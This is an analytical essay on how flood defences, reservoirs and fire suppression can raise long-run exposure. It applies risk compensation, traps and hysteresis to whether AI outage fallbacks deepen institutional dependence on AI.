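In the 1960s, engineers built a levee along the west bank of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh but not along the east bank. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, compared a protected rural area on the west bank with an unprotected one on the east bank. They also compared two west-bank towns, Sirajganj and Gaibandha. Sirajganj has the stronger levee, which engineers raised and reinforced in the 1990s.

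Population density rose everywhere, but it rose more in the places with better protection. The two towns had grown at similar rates before the levee, and afterwards Sirajganj grew much faster. As a check, Ferdous and colleagues compared two more districts over about 30 years. The protected one gained 22 people per square kilometre a year and the unprotected one gained 10. They acknowledge that migration and a shortage of other places to live may explain part of the growth. The growth of Sirajganj could also have led to the reinforcement there, since a larger town gave the government more to protect.

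Ferdous and colleagues compared death rates from a severe flood in 2017. In rural areas, the rate was 3 per 100,000 people in the protected area and 1 in the unprotected one. In the towns, it was 2 in the better-protected town and 1 in the other. The water covered a similar share of the land in protected and unprotected areas, 59 and 55 per cent. The researchers suggest that people behind the levee had become complacent and were less prepared.

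This part of the evidence is weak. These rates amount to roughly nine deaths across all four areas when applied to the 2011 census populations, so one capsized boat could have changed the result. The areas also differ in other ways, such as literacy: 75 per cent of people in Gaibandha could read, compared with 63 per cent in Sirajganj. And the flood maps don't show how many people lived on the flooded land.

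The levee also brought clear benefits. Areas with more protection suffered less damage from ordinary floods and had more investment and higher farm incomes. In the protected rural area, 42 per cent of people had electricity, compared with 21 per cent across the river. A family in the protected area might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk in a flood like the one in 2017 in exchange for drier fields in most other years.

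UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that researchers led by Nicholas Pinter modelled floods of four sizes, with and without the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi. The levee prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without it, because a failure would be so destructive. The levee also pushes water onto its neighbours, raising floods at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. These results concern buildings already there, so they show that a levee can raise some people's risk even if nobody else moves in.

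### Reservoirs and the demand for water

Reservoirs can lead to a similar problem with drought. The 2019 review by Di Baldassarre and colleagues describes two processes. In the supply-demand cycle, a new reservoir lets farms and cities grow until their demand catches up with the supply, and people use the next drought to argue for another reservoir. In the reservoir effect, people who rely on a secure supply become less able to cope without it, so a severe drought can do more harm than it would have before.

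Suppose a town uses 80 units of water a year. The river provides 100 in a normal year and 60 in a drought, and old wells can add 15, so the town is 5 units short in a drought year. A new reservoir that can add 40 units a year ends these shortages. Over the next 30 years the town grows until it uses 100 units, and it closes the wells because nobody has needed them. It can still get through a short drought, with 60 units from the river and 40 from the reservoir. But if a drought lasts long enough to empty the reservoir, the town is 40 units short each year, compared with 5 before the reservoir was built.

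The shortage has grown from 5 units to 40. Higher demand accounts for 20 of the extra 35, and the closed wells account for the other 15. Limits on growth would have prevented only the increase from demand. To prevent the rest, the town would have had to pay for wells it hardly ever used.

The review recommends reducing demand, pricing water to reflect its scarcity and drawing on several sources in a drought. It also warns that preparing for drought can make floods worse. Managers who keep reservoirs as full as possible leave less room for heavy rain, which the review says contributed to the disastrous 2011 flood in Brisbane, Australia.

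Extra water doesn't necessarily reach the people who need it most. In Lilongwe, Malawi, new reservoirs meant for people with little or no service mainly gave a steadier supply to people who already had service. The review describes mechanisms and cases like this one but doesn't estimate how much demand a typical reservoir creates, so the evidence on reservoirs is less exact than the evidence on levees.

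### What building rules can change

The levee effect is not inevitable. Ding and colleagues found faster growth behind levees over the whole period, but the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s. They attribute this to laws that restrained building on floodplains, the kind of restriction White had found missing in 1945. The timing supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Developers may also have run out of good sites behind levees, or preferred to build elsewhere for other reasons.

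American flood rules now depend heavily on official maps of the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent in any year, or about 26 per cent over a 30-year mortgage. Anyone who buys a home there with a loan from a federally backed or regulated lender must take out flood insurance and meet special building requirements. These obligations don't apply to homes just outside the mapped boundary.

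Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, asked whether the floodplain boundary itself misleads people. They divided the land in 2,330 counties into bands by distance from the mapped floodplain. By 2019, 24 per cent of all developed land lay within 250 metres outside the boundary. People had built on 15 per cent of the land in that band, compared with 6 per cent of the land inside the floodplain and 4 per cent of the land more than 2 kilometres away. Sanchez and colleagues argue that a map with only two categories makes land just outside the boundary look safe.

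Floods also reach buildings outside the mapped floodplain. In 2018, Hurricane Florence flooded 5,490 buildings inside the mapped floodplain in Beaufort County, North Carolina, and another 1,989 outside it but within 250 metres of its edge.

The evidence that the map causes people to build near the line is much weaker. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 18 per cent in the nearest band and by 17 to 20 per cent in all the bands outside the floodplain, so building did not grow unusually fast at the edge. The next band out was almost as built up, with 14 per cent of its land developed. People have long settled near rivers and coasts for work, transport and pleasant surroundings, which could have produced the same pattern without any map. Inside the floodplain, developed land grew more slowly, by 13 per cent, as one would expect if the rules discouraged building there.

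A levee can also remove rules that would have limited construction behind it. According to UC Davis, official hazard maps leave out land behind levees that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has accredited. People who buy there may see no small floods to remind them of the risk and have no legal duty to insure.

### When protection raises exposure

Exposure is most likely to grow where there is empty land to build on, though empty land doesn't guarantee growth. Pinter suggests that a levee makes sense when the people and buildings it protects are concentrated, valuable and already there. He thinks downtown Sacramento in California meets this test. His example of a mistake is Natomas, a nearby floodplain that was largely undeveloped before a levee was built and billions of dollars of construction followed. At two of the sites that Ding and colleagues use as examples of limited growth,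 the floodplain was fully urban before the levee was built, so there was no room for a large increase. At two others, the levee protected farmland, and the land stayed mostly rural.

Who pays for the damage also affects who moves in. In the earlier example, a house behind the levee loses 1,000 a year on average. If its owner pays an insurance premium of 1,000, only people who value the location at more than that will want to move in. If the government covers every loss, a household that values the location at 200 a year will also come, and taxpayers will pay 1,000 a year so that it can gain 200. White made a similar argument for insurance, which he thought would push unprofitable uses off the floodplain and let successful ones stay.

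How a defence fails affects how much harm the extra settlement can cause. White noted that a flood which overtops a levee does the maximum damage, whereas reservoirs, diversions and wider channels still reduce the damage when a flood exceeds their capacity. He still suspected that reservoirs and wider channels might raise average losses if built without land-use rules, though he called the evidence "meager".

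Frequent floods can have the opposite effect to levees, because people learn from them. The Meuse flooded in 1993 and again in 1995, and the second flood caused much smaller economic losses although it was about as severe. The 2019 review calls this the adaptation effect. Ferdous and colleagues cite research that finds less adaptation where flood defences are very strong and people trust them.

People can also prepare without frequent floods to remind them. In 2017 the Jamuna reached its highest recorded level at one measuring station, but fewer people died in Bangladesh per square kilometre flooded than in earlier major floods. Researchers attribute this partly to better forecasts and warnings, and partly to education and experience. All four areas that Ferdous and colleagues studied had a warning system, which may be one reason so few people died on either bank.

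## Does safer AI lead to more dependence?

Levees can attract enough new building to cancel part of the safety they provide. Outage tools might have a similar effect on AI by making it safe to delegate more decisions. This entrenchment argument has four premises:

1. Fear of failure restrains delegation. In its first year, the benefits agency leaves most claims to caseworkers partly because an AI outage would leave claimants unpaid.
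2. Resilience reduces that fear. Once a standby model takes over within seconds, managers stop worrying about the next outage.
3. Delegation rises as a result. The managers move more claims to the AI system.
4. Delegation costs people influence. Fewer caseworkers remain who could refuse to apply a cruel rule.

If all four premises are true, the tools can reduce human influence even when they work as intended. A standby model won't lead to more delegation if a law, rather than fear of outages, keeps the caseworkers in their jobs. If the agency was going to delegate everything anyway, the standby model only prevents some late payments to claimants.

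### Safer cars and riskier drivers

The first three premises describe a case of risk compensation, which is riskier behaviour in response to a safety improvement. The best-known study of it is about cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government made several safety features compulsory in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash.

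Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the safety devices required in cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that other responses, including changes in how people drove, had cancelled almost all of this gain. His data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

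Later studies found much less compensation. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of Peltzman's pattern. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the devices' direct benefit appeared far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

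Research on helmets is more mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks that a helmet couldn't make safer. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which only men rode faster with them. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023), a review of earlier meta-analyses, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in cyclists' behaviour.

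This is good evidence that people rarely compensate in full, but much of it concerns how carefully people do something, not how much they do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where the care level is how cautiously a person drives each mile and the activity level is how many miles they drive. Robertson measured car occupants' deaths per 100 million miles, and that rate would not have risen if safer cars had led people to drive twice as far with the same care. Delegation is an activity level, so managers at the benefits agency might check each AI decision as carefully as before and still hand over twice as many.

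### How safety work can raise the risk

Compensation can in theory be more than complete, as a simple model of an AI company shows. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work, and the company chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely people use it. The AI either causes a catastrophe or is safe. The chance that it is safe is

P = exp(−C ÷ S),

so more capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the company gets C + k. The constant k is how much better the company considers a world without AI than a catastrophe, which it values at zero. Its expected payoff is therefore

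exp(−C ÷ S) × (C + k).

Raising C a little increases the payoff after survival but makes survival less likely. The two effects balance when (C + k) ÷ S = 1, so the company chooses C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k = 1, the results are as follows.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
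| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

If C had stayed at 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead the company triples C, and the chance falls to 0.47. The company is acting sensibly by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises in every row.

Whether safety work raises the chance of survival depends on k. At k = 0, the company considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work others do. If k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival. Overestimating safety also lowers the chance of survival. If S is 2 and k is 1, but the company believes S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the true chance of survival is only 0.22.

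The model also assumes that the company always gains from more capability. If useful capability is capped at 3, the company reaches the cap at S = 4, and further safety work reduces the risk. At S = 12, the chance of survival is back up to 0.78. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anybody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying so common that more people died, and later ones made each flight much safer without giving pilots a reason to fly recklessly.

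Some critics doubt that this reasoning currently applies to AI. Safety work can cause compensation only if safety concerns are holding people back. If AI companies are already going as fast as money and technology allow, they can't respond to safer AI by going faster, so safety work simply reduces the risk. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 is evidence that fear of an accident now restrains at least some development. But one company's pause is weak evidence of how much others would speed up if they felt safer.

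Compensation also takes time, because a company needs months or years to build the more powerful system that safety work has made acceptable. Until then, the safety work reduces risk. The delay makes compensation hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change a year after a safety improvement may have looked too early.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more radical argument against some AI safety work. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so the friend should refuse.

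Their version for AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it while AI keeps improving.
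4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but few people would accept the conclusion. They ask which premise is wrong.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, as an example shows. Suppose an AI system's power grows by one unit a year, the damage from a failure is the square of its power, and the chance of failure is 20 per cent a year. The expected damage from the first failure is 45. A safety measure that halves the annual chance to 10 per cent delays the first failure on average and raises its expected damage to 190. But if people retire the system after five years, it may never fail, and the same measure reduces the expected damage from 5.7 to 4.0.

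Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists say safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always relies on fallible people and devices and requires precision, while causing damage doesn't. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse than an early one.

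Holists, who look beyond the first failure, might argue that people learn more from a serious accident, that AI's benefits outweigh the harm, or that preventing small disasters is worthwhile even if a large one is inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to the next climb, and that nobody can be confident about the balance of benefits and harms. They add that AI that seems safe may attract more money, which could bring the large disaster sooner. This last point is the closest to the entrenchment argument.

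Mitigation, the remaining reply, means softening the fall, for example with cushions at the foot of the cliff. Most outage tools are a form of mitigation because they limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation unless it encourages faster development of more powerful AI. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea because, although they help the climber get higher, she could grab one to slow her fall. Practised caseworkers at the benefits agency are like the handles because they make it safer to rely on AI and also reduce the harm when it fails.

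The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exclude sterilising surgical instruments and locking a front door, because neither obviously makes a later failure more dangerous. The argument also has limited relevance to gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence without any failure that kills 10,000 people.

### Delegation without a disaster

In a simpler model of the entrenchment argument, the benefits agency delegates a share d of its claims to AI, from 0 to 1, and gains a benefit of d. Its expected loss from outages is r × d² ÷ 2, where r measures how damaging outages are. The loss grows faster than d because each extra claim delegated adds to the backlog in an outage and leaves fewer practised caseworkers to deal with it. Better fallbacks reduce r.

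Delegating a little more brings an extra benefit of 1 per unit and an extra loss of r × d per unit. The agency delegates more until these are equal, at d = 1 ÷ r, or until it has delegated everything.

| Damage from outages (r) | Share delegated | Expected outage loss | Loss if the share had stayed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.031 |
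| 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.016 |

As fallbacks reduce r from 4 to 1, the agency delegates so many more claims that outage losses quadruple. The next improvement, from 1 to 0.5, halves the losses because the agency has no claims left to delegate. The last two rows show the situation the critics describe, where safety fears no longer limit delegation and better fallbacks are purely beneficial.

A real agency would probably react less strongly, because hiring rules, contracts and habit slow it down. If fallbacks reduced r from 4 to 1 but delegation rose only from 25 to 40 per cent, the expected outage loss would fall from 0.125 to 0.08. An economist would call this partial compensation and count the fallbacks as a success, but the caseworkers' share of decisions would have fallen from 75 to 60 per cent. With r at 1, if delegation rises from 25 per cent but stays below 50 per cent, the agency loses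 less to outages and its caseworkers make fewer of the decisions.

The entrenchment argument therefore requires much less than full risk compensation. Robertson's estimate of 37,000 fewer deaths is strong evidence against Peltzman's claim, which was about the total harm from accidents. A similar finding that harm from AI outages had fallen would not refute the claim that people had lost influence, because that claim requires only that people delegate more to AI. The size of the increase still matters, since one percentage point would hardly affect anyone's influence.

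The benefit could also outweigh the lost influence in some cases. Suppose delegation causes claimants a loss of influence valued at 0.6 × d, which the agency ignores. At r = 4, the agency's net gain is 0.125 and the claimants' loss is 0.15, so the total is −0.025. The total is −0.1 at r = 1 and +0.15 at r = 0.5. Better fallbacks therefore make the total worse before they improve it, and claimants never get their influence back. Adding the two figures assumes that savings can make up for lost influence and that claimants receive some of the savings. A claimant who wanted a say in the rules might reject both assumptions.

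Insurance against outages could increase delegation further. If an insurer covers all losses for a fixed premium, an extra delegated claim costs the agency nothing. The agency will then delegate everything, even at r = 4, where the expected loss of 2 is twice the benefit. If the premium rises with the expected loss, the agency will stop at 25 per cent again. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurers can reduce harm overall when they monitor customers, set premiums by risk and refuse careless customers. But an insurer has reason to control only the losses it may have to pay for, and it would not have to compensate claimants for losing influence over a rule.

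Human fallbacks also reduce r. If caseworkers practise working without AI for one week each quarter, managers have less to fear from an outage and may delegate more during the other twelve weeks. The model treats this rota the same as a standby AI, but only the rota keeps people who understand the rules. The fourth premise is therefore weaker for human fallbacks than for machine ones.

### What holds delegation back

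The first premise is that fear of failure restrains delegation. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They surveyed 306 people who build or run AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps with some independence) and studied 20 cases in detail. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance.

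Developers give unreliable agents less freedom. In 68 per cent of the deployed systems, an agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent of the systems relied mainly on people to judge the results. Some agents could write a bug report for an engineer but not change the live software. Others needed a person's approval at critical steps or worked only for a company's own staff, who could spot mistakes quickly. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), a study of how well AI models handle realistic tasks, says such limits exist because models were not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, developers will probably relax the limits as models improve.

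However, the developers seem to have worried mainly about wrong actions and poor results. A standby model protects against an outage but doesn't make the main model's answers more accurate. If the benefits agency delegates only 20 per cent of its claims because the AI system makes too many mistakes, a second data centre gives managers no reason to delegate more. The survey therefore supports the first premise for failures in general, but much more weakly for outages.

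Reliability targets can also determine how many people stay involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At an agency with 800 claims a day, that is 314 reviews compared with 237. If a review takes as long as a decision, the second system needs 38 fewer caseworkers. Managers who keep people only to meet the target would have no reason to keep those 38, even though the service would be no more reliable.

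Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of what people do as they get used to an AI agent. It studied users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Users can approve each action before Claude takes it, or let Claude work and interrupt when they see a problem. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude take every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users did this more often, but they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

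Experience therefore seems to change how people oversee an agent. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and watch for trouble. This fits the third premise, because people delegate more as they gain confidence, but it counts against the idea that confident users stop paying attention. Some of the difference may come from who the users are. People who dislike Claude Code probably give up before they gain much experience, and those who stay may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

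Anthropic also found that users let Claude work on its own for longer. Among the longest sessions, the time before Claude stopped rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to a summary of the study. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The five hours and the 45 minutes are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need, and an AI agent may work much faster.

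An overhang would mean that something is holding delegation back, as the entrenchment argument requires. That could be fear, but programmers may also not have thought of longer tasks to give the agent, or may enjoy doing those tasks themselves. The study also concerns software, where a programmer can usually test the result and undo a mistake. An agency that wrongly refuses someone's housing support can't always do that. The argument most needs evidence that adding a fallback leads an organisation to delegate more, which neither Anthropic nor Pan and colleagues examined.

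### Google's Chubby

The best-documented case of reliability leading to dependence comes from ordinary software, an internal Google service called Chubby. It helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which machine is in charge. Each installation normally has several copies of the service, so another can take over if the lead copy fails. The global installation has five copies in widely separated parts of the world and almost never goes down.

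Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, reports 61 outages in a sample equivalent to running one installation for 700 days. In 52 of them, service returned in under 30 seconds, too quickly to affect most applications much. But Google's developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new lead copy. This made a brief interruption about a hundred times longer and spread it to about a hundred times more machines.

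Dependence was also slow to reverse. One project stored a little information in Chubby, which its designers never meant for large amounts of data. Two other services copied the method for many more users, and eventually their data took up more space than everything else in Chubby combined. Google limited file sizes and asked the teams to move their data elsewhere, but the move took about a year.

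Google first tried to prevent such problems by reviewing teams' plans, supplying software that shielded applications from Chubby's outages, and using the inquiry after each outage to make applications less sensitive to the next. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its guide to running reliable services, explains that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised. Engineers therefore later set a target for Chubby's availability and tried not to exceed it by much. If real failures had not used up the downtime permitted for the quarter, the engineers took the global service down on purpose. Teams that had assumed Chubby would never fail discovered their mistake soon after adding the dependency, when it was still fairly easy to remove.

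A service with an availability target of 99.99 per cent, for example, may be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If it has failed for only three minutes, the engineers can switch it off for another ten. Users lose those ten minutes of service, but if a team's application fails as a result, the team learns about the problem while engineers are ready to restore Chubby at once.

Chubby supports the second and third premises more directly than the studies of AI users do, because it was so reliable that developers built systems that could not work without it. The evidence comes from Google's own accounts, which don't include how many teams did this or how much the planned outages reduced the problem. Also, no one lost political influence when an application stopped working.

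Google's planned outages were also meant only to make teams cope when Chubby was unavailable, and most teams could keep using it the rest of the time. Managers at the benefits agency might respond to a planned outage of the main AI model by buying a standby model, which would let them pass the next test and delegate more. If engineers switched off every AI model for the test, the managers would need caseworkers to pass it, though they could still delegate almost everything between tests.

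## When resilience preserves the wrong arrangement

The entrenchment argument requires delegation to rise, but a standby model could also affect human influence at an agency that never automates another decision. By the fifth year, the benefits agency's AI system decides 95 per cent of claims. Even if that share never rises, the standby model might make it harder for a later minister to have people decide those claims again.

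Researchers who study how societies and ecosystems affect each other call the general problem undesirable resilience, the capacity of a harmful arrangement to survive shocks and attempts to change it. Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems*, list antibiotic resistance, chronic poverty and concentrated power among the examples other researchers have proposed. They found that it gets much less attention than resilience in general. In nine research fields, 17,505 papers from 2000 to 2018 used the word "resilience", while about 4,300 used any of ten terms for its undesirable form, such as "lock-in" and "social trap".

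One of their examples resembles provider diversity. A multinational food company can protect itself against droughts, wars and financial crashes by acquiring land in many countries, so that one failed harvest doesn't cut off its supply. But this can leave small farmers with less food and less power. The company may also be able to wait out a protest in any one country, because it can manage for a season without that country's harvest.

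### The adaptive cycle and its traps

C. S. Holling and Lance Gunderson's adaptive cycle (*Panarchy*, 2002) describes how arrangements like these form and end. A forest can illustrate its four phases. Fast-growing plants colonise open ground (growth). Over decades, trees take up more and more of the light, water and nutrients (conservation). A fire or insect plague then breaks up what has accumulated (release), and for a short time many different plants can take hold (reorganisation). The next forest may resemble the old one or differ from it.

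The benefits agency might go through something similar. Managers try several ways of using AI, then build their contracts, forms and job descriptions around one of them. A serious breakdown would free money and staff for another arrangement, and for a few months the minister could choose among several. She has good reason to prevent breakdowns, because they hurt claimants. But a standby model that prevents every breakdown also removes the period when the agency is easiest to change.

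A rigidity trap is a highly connected, tightly controlled system that suppresses change. Carpenter and Brock (2008), in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, built a mathematical model in which too much control erodes the capacity to adapt and raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. They contrast this with a poverty trap, in which connections are so loose that people can't bring together the ideas and resources to solve their problems.

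The agency could be in a rigidity trap while its claimants are in a poverty trap. Refused claimants mostly don't know one another, and each deals with the agency alone. In Carpenter and Brock's model, an outside shock can produce a pulse of adaptive capacity that pulls a system out of a poverty trap. An outage that left 4,000 people unpaid on the same morning might do this by giving them a common grievance and a reason to meet. This application goes well beyond the model, and nobody should leave people unpaid to help them organise.

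### A century of fighting forest fires

Fire policy in the American West is a well-known example of an arrangement that outlasted the reasons for it. Many of the region's dry pine forests used to burn every few years or decades, in low fires that killed seedlings and shrubs but left the large trees standing. Lightning started some of these fires, and Native Americans lit others on purpose. In August 1910, fires burned about 3 million acres, mostly in Idaho and Montana, and killed more than 80 people. The US Forest Service then resolved to put out every fire. From 1935, its crews aimed to control each one by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Governments also restricted burning by Native Americans, so fewer people learned how to do it.

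Every fire that firefighters put out left brush, dead wood and young trees to feed a later one. Firefighters became very good at their work, and the policy looked like a success for decades while this fuel built up. The young trees grew tall enough to carry flames into the crowns of the old ones. Fires that escaped the crews became harder to stop, which strengthened the case for more crews and aircraft. The Forest Service reports that it spent 16 per cent of its budget on fire in 1995 and more than half in 2015. This left less money for thinning the forests and deliberately burning them in mild weather, which would have reduced the fuel.

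The Forest Service gave up its ten o'clock rule in 1978, but it couldn't let the forests burn as they once had, because they held far more fuel and many more people lived beside them. Even deliberate burning had become riskier. In 2022, two burns that the Forest Service had started in New Mexico escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history. The agency then suspended planned burning nationwide for 90 days, which delayed the move away from the old policy.

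*The US Fire Learning Network* (Butler and Goldstein, 2010) describes American fire management as a rigidity trap and presents a network of collaborating groups as a way out. *Examining fire-prone forest landscapes as coupled human and natural systems* (Spies, White and colleagues) similarly argues that feedback between people and forests can hold back better policy, and that institutions and social networks can counteract this.

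Firefighting only partly explains today's large fires. Hotter, drier weather has contributed, and some high mountain forests always burned rarely and severely, so decades of suppression changed them less. The policy also saved lives and towns, so its defenders could point to benefits every summer while the fuel slowly built up. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) lists such "masking effects" among the things that make traps worse, and warns that piecemeal change won't break such traps.

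Once hardwood trees have taken over a longleaf pine forest, the return of frequent fires might not bring back the pines. In a simple model of these forests, hardwoods take over completely when fires come more than seven years apart. When fires are more frequent, both pine and hardwood forests are stable, so a forest that has turned to hardwood can stay that way.

### Hysteresis

This is an example of hysteresis, in which the way back differs from the way in. People who want to restore the old state have to push conditions well past the point at which they lost it. The standard example is a shallow lake like the one described earlier, which can be clear or murky. A simple model of it is

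dx/dt = a − bx + x² ÷ (1 + x²).

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. Farms and towns add phosphorus at rate a. The term bx is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water, for example by flowing out or sinking to the bottom. The last term is the rate at which the sediment releases phosphorus back into the water. It is tiny when x is small, rises steeply as the lake becomes murky, and levels off at 1. All quantities are in scaled units. *Network resilience* (2020) gives a more general version in which the size and steepness of the last term can vary.

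With b at 0.52, the lake settles at the following levels as people slowly raise the inflow from 0.01 to 0.08 and then lower it again.

| Inflow (a) | Phosphorus as inflow rises | Phosphorus as inflow falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The water stays fairly clear until the inflow passes about 0.073, when the clear state disappears and phosphorus climbs to about six times its previous level. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 hardly helps. The lake clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020, little more than a quarter of the level at which it turned murky.

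The difference comes from phosphorus released by the sediment. At an inflow of 0.04, the sediment of a clear lake releases about a fifth as much phosphorus as people add. In a murky lake with the same inflow, it releases about 15 times as much, so the amount people add hardly matters any more.

How far the inflow must fall to clear the lake depends on b, the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water. When b is 0.6, the lake turns murky once the inflow rises to 0.102 and clears once it falls to 0.090. Above about 0.65, there is no sudden change. Below 0.5, a murky lake stays murky even if people stop adding phosphorus. A fall in b from 0.52 to 0.48 therefore makes it impossible, rather than just hard, to restore a murky lake by cutting the inflow.

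Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues note in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* that in real lakes, too, the phosphorus inflow at which a lake clears is often lower than the one at which it turned murky. At Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the water plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it was below 0.10. But wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up mud there, which blocked the light that plants needed, and this was a bigger obstacle than phosphorus from the sediment. Managers who had relied on the equation would have expected hysteresis for the wrong reason and might have chosen the wrong remedy.

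The theory also has limits for lakes in general. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on such shifts, counts shallow lakes among the best-documented cases but describes their two stable states as "posited". Some lakes regularly switch back and forth, apparently because the plants that clear the water also help build up nutrients that eventually end the plants' dominance.

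A temporary shock can sometimes clear a murky lake when a moderate cut in inflow can't. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur argue in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes* that flushing a lake for a while may be enough to get rid of blue-green algae, which survive in dim water and make it dimmer. Similarly, in the simple model, a murky lake with an inflow of 0.04 holds 1.25 units of phosphorus, but if flushing brings this below about 0.66, the lake then clears by itself. At an inflow of 0.08, the same flushing has no lasting effect, because the lake has no clear state to return to.

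### Dependence on AI as a murky lake

For the benefits agency, x would be its dependence on AI, meaning how hard it would be to stop using it. The other parts of the model also have rough counterparts at the agency.

| In the lake | At the agency | How a standby model might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow of phosphorus | Pressure to delegate, such as budget cuts and cheaper AI | Raises it slightly, because outages cost less |
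| Removal of phosphorus | Recruitment, training and practice without AI | Lowers it if managers cut these to save money |
| Release from the sediment | Lost skills, closed training routes and procedures that assume an AI system | Raises it if more procedures come to assume that some AI is always available |
| Flushing | A long interruption that forces people to decide claims | Prevents it |

Nobody has measured these quantities at a real institution, and the equation's numbers don't apply to an office. The comparison is useful only if dependence causes enough further dependence to produce two thresholds, which a simpler calculation can show.

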